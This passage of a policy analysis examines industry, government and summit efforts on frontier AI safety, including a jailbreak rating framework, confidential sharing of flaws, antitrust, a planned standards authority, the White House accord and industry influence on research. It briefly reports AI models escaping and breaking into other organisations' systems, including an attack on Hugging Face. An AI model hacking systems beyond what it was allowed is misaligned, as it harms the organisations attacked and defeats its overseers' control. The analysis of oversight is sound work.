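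Each member has one seat on the board, and there are no outside directors. Most of the directors work on policy or public affairs for their companies. The Forum's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $3 million, about a third of what the Partnership on AI received in 2024. It has the American tax status of a business association, which would allow it to lobby, but Meserole told Congress that it has a policy against lobbying.

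Much of the Forum's work is public. It manages the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to researchers, and publishes guides to securing models, testing them and setting the thresholds at which a developer should add safeguards. Outside experts join some of its discussions. A group that included outside biosafety specialists helped prepare a March 2025 proposal on how to handle the results of biological tests. The proposal sorted the results into information for the public, for trusted experts only, and for the company alone.

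The Frontier Model Forum's more recent *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a method for scoring jailbreaks that could help hackers. Assessors consider how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Companies could use the scores to fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first and to compare findings with each other.

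The Forum has not yet shown that different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, but it plans to test this. Outsiders can comment on the method until 21 December 2026. The Forum will then consult its members about which suggestions to adopt, so the companies keep control of the document.

### What passes between the members

In March 2025 all the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share confidential information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

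1. Flaws in models or their safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
2. Threats, which include attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and information about who is behind them.
3. Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, hack into computers or act on its own.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. For example, they may use a rival's report to improve their filters or design a test, but not to make their products more competitive in other ways.

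This agreement took about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers. The Forum had also tried simpler methods. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse, the Forum made sure the relevant researchers at other companies knew about them.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a defender or an attacker. In May the Forum added that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

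Outsiders cannot check this, because the Forum gave no examples of an attack that a shared warning had stopped. It also did not say how many reports the members exchanged, who sent them, or how long they took to arrive. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already noted that very few details of the mechanism were public. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But the Forum could publish a yearly count of reports and repairs without revealing any jailbreaks. A breakdown by company would also show whether all six contribute reports or some only read them.

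Only Forum members can use this channel, so a warning sent through it would not have reached Hugging Face, a non-member that OpenAI's models attacked in July 2026, though OpenAI noticed the escape too late to warn anyone. Academics who find a jailbreak that works on several companies' models cannot use the channel either.

The Forum's founding mandate was to share information with companies, governments and other interested parties. It intends to begin with other frontier developers and explore what it could share with governments. Its plans for 2026 do not mention rights groups.

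The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority that something serious has happened, usually because the law requires it. If taking part in a confidential exchange could trigger a duty to report, companies would share less. The greatest loss would be information about near misses, which companies may have no legal duty to report but which their rivals could learn from. This is a good argument for separate channels, but companies also benefit from them because regulators will learn less if more incidents can be treated as near misses. The Forum wants the companies that would have to report to help define which incidents are reportable.

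### Competition law

Companies that cooperate on safety may also break competition law. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that loses a private antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage it caused. Felstead considers four types of agreement that might raise antitrust problems: agreements to restrict output, fix prices, divide up a market, or exchange commercially sensitive information.

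The antitrust risk depends heavily on what the companies do together. If they all agreed to pause development once a model passed a danger threshold, they would be restricting output, whatever their motive. Pooled computing or joint safety research might reveal a company's costs and plans to its rivals. Sharing a report that only describes a jailbreak is much safer, because it reveals little about prices or future products. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

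Felstead argues that the fear of a lawsuit can discourage useful cooperation even if the companies would win. It has also become harder for companies to know what the law allows, because in December 2024 the two agencies withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had published in 2000. Anthropic asked the government in 2024 for guidance on permissible safety work. In June 2026 Meserole was still asking for clarity about what companies could share under antitrust and export-control law, particularly about the copying of models by distillation.

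Felstead proposes that Congress pass legislation modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research, and that regulators issue guidance using powers they already have. Felstead focuses mainly on direct cooperation between companies, which can go deeper than an association's work. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

Both kinds of legislation have American precedents. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. But Congress gave it an expiry date and let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025. It was also written for attacks on computer systems, and may not cover a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 offers more limited protection. Companies that register a joint research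 project can still face an antitrust suit, but the court must weigh the project's benefits, and the companies pay only actual damages if they lose.

A narrow antitrust exemption for flaws and threats would probably be enough to protect the Forum's exchange. An exemption for anything companies called safety would be dangerous, because they could use it to keep out competitors. Joint pauses are the hardest case because they might be the most valuable form of cooperation in an emergency, but they look most like the behaviour that antitrust law is meant to prevent. A government that wanted a pause could avoid this problem by ordering one itself.

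The law cannot be the only reason companies are reluctant to learn from each other, since they have been slow to copy even what their rivals publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' public plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, and it would not have needed a confidential channel to do so because all the plans were public.

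The plans also contain few firm promises, whether on sharing warnings or anything else. Stelling and colleagues found that most plans used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about important decisions, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its word. The researchers scored the documents rather than the companies' conduct, and some companies may do more than they promise.

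Several companies measured the risk of their models relative to that of competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry. Better information about rivals could make the problem worse, since a company that learns of a competitor's weak safeguards has an excuse to relax its own.

### A standards authority without a government

The Frontier Model Forum can advise its members but cannot make them do anything. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI models before their release. His proposal was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US brokerage firms. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis expected most of the money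 to come from industry, because the organisation would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power.

At first the government seemed likely to take part. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator, with input from industry. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the two sides could soon agree on a body like FINRA. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to a report by The Information cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). In September the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

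Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, gives the fullest list of its reported functions. The body would turn laboratories' existing voluntary promises into specific standards, support outside testing before models are released, write rules for reporting incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. A working group was still discussing whether the body should also test models itself, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive.

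### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA resembles the companies' plan in that it is a private non-profit funded mostly by the firms it regulates, but its power comes from the law. The Securities Exchange Act requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels has to stop dealing with the public. FINRA can therefore demand a firm's records, fine it, or ban its employees from the industry.

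The law also puts FINRA under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency that approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more members from outside the industry than from within it. Even so, in 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

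The planned Authority would have neither the legal power nor the supervision. Stan reports that the companies have not set out how it would enforce its standards. It could probably fine members if they had agreed to this by contract, or publicly name those that broke the rules. But a company that objected could leave and go on releasing models. Expulsion would hurt a company only if others cared about membership, for instance if insurers or large customers refused to deal with non-members.

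Outside experts would work mainly as testers and auditors, according to these accounts, which do not mention board seats for academics or rights groups. The full title of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) also raises the question of who would choose the watchdogs. If the companies controlled the Authority and the Authority set the auditors' qualifications, the companies would still have a large say in who audited them. They could reduce this problem by following FINRA, which is known as an industry-run body but has a majority of outsiders on its board.

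### Objections from rivals and critics

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs rules but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere has an obvious commercial interest in the answer, and its safety plan had the lowest score in Stelling and colleagues' review. But his objection does not depend on Cohere's record, because if a standard required expensive tests for every model, Google could afford them more easily than a small company could.

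Gomez's worry also has a precedent. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable under antitrust law because people connected with one maker of boiler safety devices had used the society's procedures to have a competitor's product described as unsafe. The planned Authority could lower this risk by publishing its reasons, letting smaller developers vote, and giving companies an independent appeal. FINRA has to satisfy the SEC that its rules do not burden competition unnecessarily, but nobody would check the Authority's rules in this way.

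Some of the largest developers may not join. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so it is willing to exchange warnings with these rivals, but it apparently does not want them to help set its rules. If Meta stayed out, members would have to meet standards that a major competitor did not, which would give each of them a reason to keep the standards easy to meet.

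Other critics reject self-regulation altogether. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI. The companies can reply that they first wanted federal oversight and the administration failed to agree on it, so without a private body there may be none for now. FINRA's history gives them some support. Its oldest predecessor began in the 1930s as a voluntary group with little control over brokers, and gained real power only after Congress passed a 1938 law providing for such associations.

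That reply works only if the companies keep asking for a law. A private body could also give Congress an excuse to do nothing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in December that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Two would rely on independent organisations to check the models, so private auditors could still have a role. Most measures in the strictest proposal would take 18 months to take effect, and a voluntary body could do useful work in the meantime.

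The three companies had apparently not launched the Authority by early December 2026. But they had promised the White House to each hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They will therefore probably have to choose their auditors before the Authority has decided what qualifications an auditor needs.

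## Consortia and agreements convened by governments

Unlike the companies behind the planned Standards Authority, a government can pass a law that obliges companies to attend, show participants classified intelligence, and protect their trade secrets from publication. It can also turn a group's conclusions into rules and fine companies that break them. But a new government can end the work or change its purpose.

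Governments have used these powers unevenly. The table compares a research consortium run by an American agency, the drafting of a European code, and an agreement between the White House and AI companies.

| Project | Who could take part | Who held the pen | What happens to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST consortium (from 2024) | Any organisation with relevant skills that passed vetting and signed a research agreement | The agency | Nothing |
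| EU code of practice (2024–2025) | Nearly 1,000 participants, with extra sessions for model providers | 13 independent experts | It must show in some other way that it obeys the law |
| White House accord (2026) | Six companies | The White House and the companies | Nothing |

### The American consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance that many organisations follow, but it does not regulate AI companies. In November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, NIST (2023) invited organisations to join a consortium that would support its new AI Safety Institute.

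Applicants to NIST's AI safety consortium had 75 days to send a letter of interest. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* reports that more than 600 did so. The agency had admitted over 200 of them by 8 February 2024, and membership later passed 280. Members included Amazon, Meta and Cisco, as well as universities, non-profits and local governments. TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* notes that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, was not on the list.

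Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard American contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside party. Under it, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay its partners. Members also paid $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. Most groups could afford the fee, but the unpaid staff time was a bigger obstacle for a small rights group, as it had been for Access Now in the Partnership on AI.

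The consortium had five working groups, which covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red teaming, and safety and security (NIST, 2024). They were supposed to help NIST carry out Biden's order, which set dates for guidance on subjects such as secure software and the labelling of AI-generated content. Members offered expertise and comments, and NIST wrote the guidance.

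It is hard to tell what the members achieved. NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", and the members met in person for the first time in December 2024 to review their progress. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that the agency had never published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST published guidance on generative AI in 2024, and members may have improved it a great deal, but without the records outsiders cannot separate their contribution from the agency's own work.

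### What the new administration changed

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order. Fortune (2025) reported the following month that the AI Safety Institute faced deep cuts. In early March, NIST sent consortium members a revised research agreement. According to *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), the new agreement removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in models' answers. Smith called the change short-sighted.

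The episode shows how much control a convener has when it also writes the contract. A member that had joined to work on discrimination had no vote on the new terms and could only accept them or leave. A member of the Partnership on AI could at least have appealed to the directors from non-profits, who held half the board seats.

The consortium then largely disappeared from public view until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. Its new aims include innovation, adoption and promoting the use of American AI. Existing members could stay if they signed an amendment, and NIST invited new applications from "technically capable organizations", which it would select first come, first served.

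Six task groups replaced the original five working groups. They cover draft standards for testing, the labelling of data used to assess risks, evaluation methods, templates for documenting AI systems, the limitations of language models, and chemical and biological security. Only the chemical and biological group explicitly restarts earlier work. The language-model group works with IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, to make the models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and susceptibility to attack. The task groups still cover security, but red teaming no longer has its own group.

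In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, NIST said it expected work to "resume in earnest" in August. Foreign organisations can apply, but individuals cannot. Each member must name in its contract everyone who will contribute, even informally.

The amended contract also restricts what members can say about the consortium. They may repost NIST's announcements or use a set paragraph that describes the research, with a disclaimer that NIST endorses no products. NIST tells them, "Any further public statements should not be made." An organisation that wants to publish an opinion article must send the agency a draft for clearance.

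Some control is reasonable, because a company could otherwise use its membership as an advertisement. But the rule also means that a digital-rights organisation would need NIST's permission to say publicly that it thought a task group was ignoring surveillance. The Chatham House Rule at the 2017 Oxford workshop was much less restrictive.

### Who the testing centre answers to

The consortium was meant to support the AI Safety Institute, which the administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. CAISSI tests models, so companies and the public both have an interest in whether it reports its findings honestly.

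In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that, about six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

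The Associated Press published an investigation on 8 November, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor had resigned after a few months. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

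Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think a closer relationship could bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more support.

The evidence about the reporting arrangement comes from anonymous sources, none of whom described an official changing a result. The end of publication is a more serious problem, because it removes the easiest way to find out whether this has happened. The Associated Press compared the centre with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. If that agency came under political pressure, engineers could still examine its figures, whereas CAISSI no longer publishes any.

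In June 2026 the British government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for people who work in computing. Assurance means checking an AI system and giving others grounds to trust it, much as an auditor does with a company's accounts. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) gives the consortium's aims as building trust in AI and helping the economy grow through responsible adoption. The government had proposed such a group in 2025 as a step towards a recognised assurance profession, with a code of ethics and agreed skills. The consortium is too new to have a record, but it could help ease the shortage of qualified outside auditors that companies face.

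### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The European Union took a more ambitious approach by tying its code to a law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but it gives little detail on how to do this. It therefore required the European Commission's AI Office to organise a code of practice that companies could follow to show that they were complying.

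In July 2024 the AI Office invited anyone with relevant expertise to take part. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September, including model developers, other businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil-society groups. The office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to do the writing. They were mostly academics and policy researchers, and none worked for a model developer. Yoshua Bengio, who was also leading the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

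One of the four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright. The others dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce them, and how companies should govern themselves. The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. After each draft, participants could comment in writing and attend online meetings. They had two weeks to comment on the first draft and less than four weeks, over Christmas, for the second. A company with a policy department could meet these deadlines more easily than a charity with one person working on AI.

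Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The AI Office had announced these at the start, on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to providers, and said it would keep the other participants informed. Such meetings have a practical use, because drafters need to know whether a test is technically possible and only the developers can tell them. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the arrangement gave the largest companies privileged access. Most other participants attended online meetings so large that they often had to type a question and hope enough people voted for it.

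The list of risks in the safety and security chapter caused the sharpest dispute. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination with cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, manipulation and loss of control. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a list of additional risks that companies could choose to consider. Industry had wanted a narrower list. Rights groups and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected to the change. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process because it thought the drafters were ignoring the threat to reliable information.

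The companies had a respectable legal argument, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants. The critics could reply that the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights. The final text was a compromise that made four risks compulsory for every signatory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over what they find.

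The drafters also changed the rules on protecting models from theft. The third draft set level 3 on RAND's scale as a minimum. In the final version, each company defines the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. This is close to what level 3 was meant to achieve, but companies are harder to compare without the common label. It is also harder to trace who asked for this change than who asked for the one on discrimination, which the two sides argued about in public.

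Google had criticised the code's requirements for outside testing. The final text kept them but exempted companies whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or who search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception could become a loophole if companies do not search hard. The safety and security chapter shrank from 16 commitments in the third draft to 10 in the final text. Companies had lobbied for a simpler code, and the US government had urged the Commission not to adopt the code.

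The chairs delivered the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. More than 20 companies had signed by the time the Act's duties for model providers took effect in August. They included Mistral, Cohere, IBM, the German company Aleph Alpha and the large American developers other than Meta, but no major Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

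Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. It has to convince the Commission by other means that it manages the same risks, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This legal backing explains why so many companies signed a voluntary code. It also made lobbying over the wording worthwhile, since each word might affect what a regulator later demanded. There was little reason to lobby as hard over the Partnership on AI's guidance, which companies could ignore.

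### The White House accord

The American government has preferred to deal with companies directly. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records promises from seven companies in July 2023 and eight more in September. In August 2026 the Trump administration agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. It did not publish the text, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Their unhappiness was reasonable, because they could not prepare for rules that only their larger competitors had read.

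On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general. The signatory companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (later statements name SpaceX instead of xAI). Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

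This time the text was public, and short enough to fit on a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
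3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way. The design is sensible because each layer can catch a failure in the one before, but it is weakened by having all four report inside the company. The committee of directors receives the auditor's findings, and the accord as Mascellino describes it gives neither the public nor the government a right to see them. METR's agreements with Anthropic involve redactions, but they at least allow METR to publish its conclusions.

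Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It created no legal duties but left open the option of making the measures law later. Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The public may want more than the accord. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed for the company, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political fund aligned with Trump. The donation is a reason not to assume that a government convener is neutral, though it does not prove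 that donations shaped the accord.

The administration then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

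The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Each agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review its compliance. The wording comes from a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

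These deadlines are useful because outsiders can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, but companies can easily meet them without making a model any safer. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so even one with lax standards could comply. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no penalty for being late. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

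The Federal Trade Commission may give the accord slightly more force, because it can sue companies that deceive consumers. A developer that falsely advertised its compliance would run a legal risk. The violation would be the false claim, however, so a company could avoid the risk by not advertising its compliance.

No university, think tank or rights group signed the accord. Under the definition used for the other forms, it is an agreement between companies and a state, and becomes a collaboration with outsiders only when the auditors begin work. Trump has said that he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety. He has not said whom he would appoint, and the board's value to civil society would depend on that.

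### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, France brought together a wider group. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

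OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Call. Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call. Its most valuable promise is the shared alerts, since an AI agent that escapes in one country can attack a company in another. None of the accord's four layers includes anything similar. The accord is firmer on testing, however, because it calls for every signatory to hire an auditor by a set date, while the Call's phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that outside testing is unnecessary.

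### Civil society at the AI summits

The Paris Call was one of many documents to come out of the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Governments have gradually let more civil-society groups into these summits but have been much slower to let them influence the results.

*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) traces how participation in the summits changed. Civil society had only a limited part at Bletchley. For the Paris summit in February 2025, France set up a steering committee and working groups with members from different sectors. Their influence varied, and access to the main event was restricted.

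Access Now's *AI Action Summit* describes the Paris summit from a participant's perspective. The organisation attended the main summit but regretted that the organisers had invited few civil-society groups, especially from outside Europe and North America, and thought they had favoured speakers from technology companies. It found the final statement well intended but empty of action, but the United States and Britain still refused to sign it. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias and disinformation, two of the subjects rights groups cared about most.

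India went further with its Delhi summit in February 2026. Before the summit, the government created working groups and expert groups. It also approved events run by outside organisations and put civil-society sessions on the official programme. Members of the public could attend. One side event, organised by the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi, drew more than 400 people from companies, governments, universities and civil society.

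The organisers did not let civil-society groups in on the day that Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration. Hickok and colleagues argue that it neglected human rights and provided no way to track whether anyone kept the voluntary promises made there. They describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite civil-society groups to speak on more and more panels but still exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions.

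Hickok and colleagues work for the two organisations behind the side event, so they have an interest in a larger role for such groups. But their account is consistent with Access Now's, and the exclusion on the day of Modi's speech is a fact. They want "mingled tracks", in which officials, companies and civil society discuss the same texts in the same room. This would give outsiders a chance to change the wording before governments settled it. It could also make agreement harder, since a declaration that more than 90 countries can accept is already very general. States would probably still bargain in private over the parts that mattered to them.

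A smaller reform would be to give the summits a permanent secretariat. Each host currently designs its own process, chooses whom to admit and has no duty to report on what happened to the previous summit's promises. Groups with little money suffer most, because they cannot plan travel or prepare proposals until the host has designed the process. Switzerland, which will hold the 2027 summit in Geneva, was confirmed as host only during the Delhi meeting.

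## Whether outside partners stay independent

A research group can work inside an AI company, or put its name to a joint report, and still not be free to criticise the company. Critics of joint work call the danger capture. Their argument has three premises:

1. Outside partners depend on AI companies for money, access to models, computing power or future jobs.
2. This dependence changes what they study and what they say.
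3. The companies gain credibility from their partners without having to change.

If all three are true, joint work may be worse than none, because the public will trust judgements that the companies have influenced. Most of the evidence is about academics, who often publish their CVs and list their funders. Much of it comes from research on AI ethics or social media rather than security.

### How much academics depend on companies

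For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the CVs and websites of 267 computer-science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for money from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could establish the funding of 149 professors, and 77 of these (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies.

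The figures were higher for professors who had published on AI ethics. Of the 33 whose funding was known, 19 had received company money directly and 32 (97%) had some financial tie. But a tie could be a single internship or a PhD fellowship many years earlier, so the 97% figure shows that contact with companies is common but doesn't measure how much professors depend on them. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected in the field.

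Individual papers depend less on company money. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of the papers acknowledged company funding, while 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The data end before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

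Academics as a group do not depend on company money. But Gnewuch and Ruas point out that acknowledgements often leave out free computing, data and models from companies. They also cite an earlier finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. A researcher who hopes to do the same has a reason not to offend a future employer. In security work, the most important kind of dependence is probably dependence on companies for access, even for a group like METR that takes no fees from developers.

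None of these studies covers think tanks or digital-rights groups.

### Whether dependence changes the research

Funding can change a field even if no researcher changes their mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can choose to fund scientists whose work already suits it, without interfering in their work.

Suppose that 100 researchers each publish one paper a year on the harms of a product. Half study its design, and half study how people use it. A company then funds 25 of those who study users, which lets each of them publish three papers a year. The share of papers about users rises from half to two-thirds (100 of 150), although nobody has lied or changed their opinion. The funded researchers may also win promotion sooner, which would make the effect last.

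Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for signs of company influence in 295 papers from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Readers could see a tie in only 20% of the papers. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support.

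Ties were unusually common in papers about how people share misinformation, and unusually rare in papers about how the platforms themselves work. Selective funding would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether companies changed researchers' interests or backed people who already had those interests. Some of the team disclosed small ties of their own, such as accommodation at two conferences that Google and Meta had paid for.

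A company that takes part in a study can also affect what counts as a finding. Meta's researchers once measured the benefits of Facebook for well-being and accepted a result if there was less than a 10% chance of seeing one that strong when no real effect existed. Meta's joint studies with academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter limit of 5% and corrected for the number of outcomes they measured.

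In one of the election studies, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who stayed off the platform. The chance of seeing this by luck was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers did not count it as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that it would have passed the test Meta used for benefits. The correction was good practice, and the problem was that Meta used a weaker standard for benefits.

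The effects of company funding measured so far in AI research are small. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, but the same tendency was stronger among publicly funded and unfunded papers. None of these studies compares what a security group published before and after it took or lost company money, which would be a better test of cause.

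### Company influence on policy

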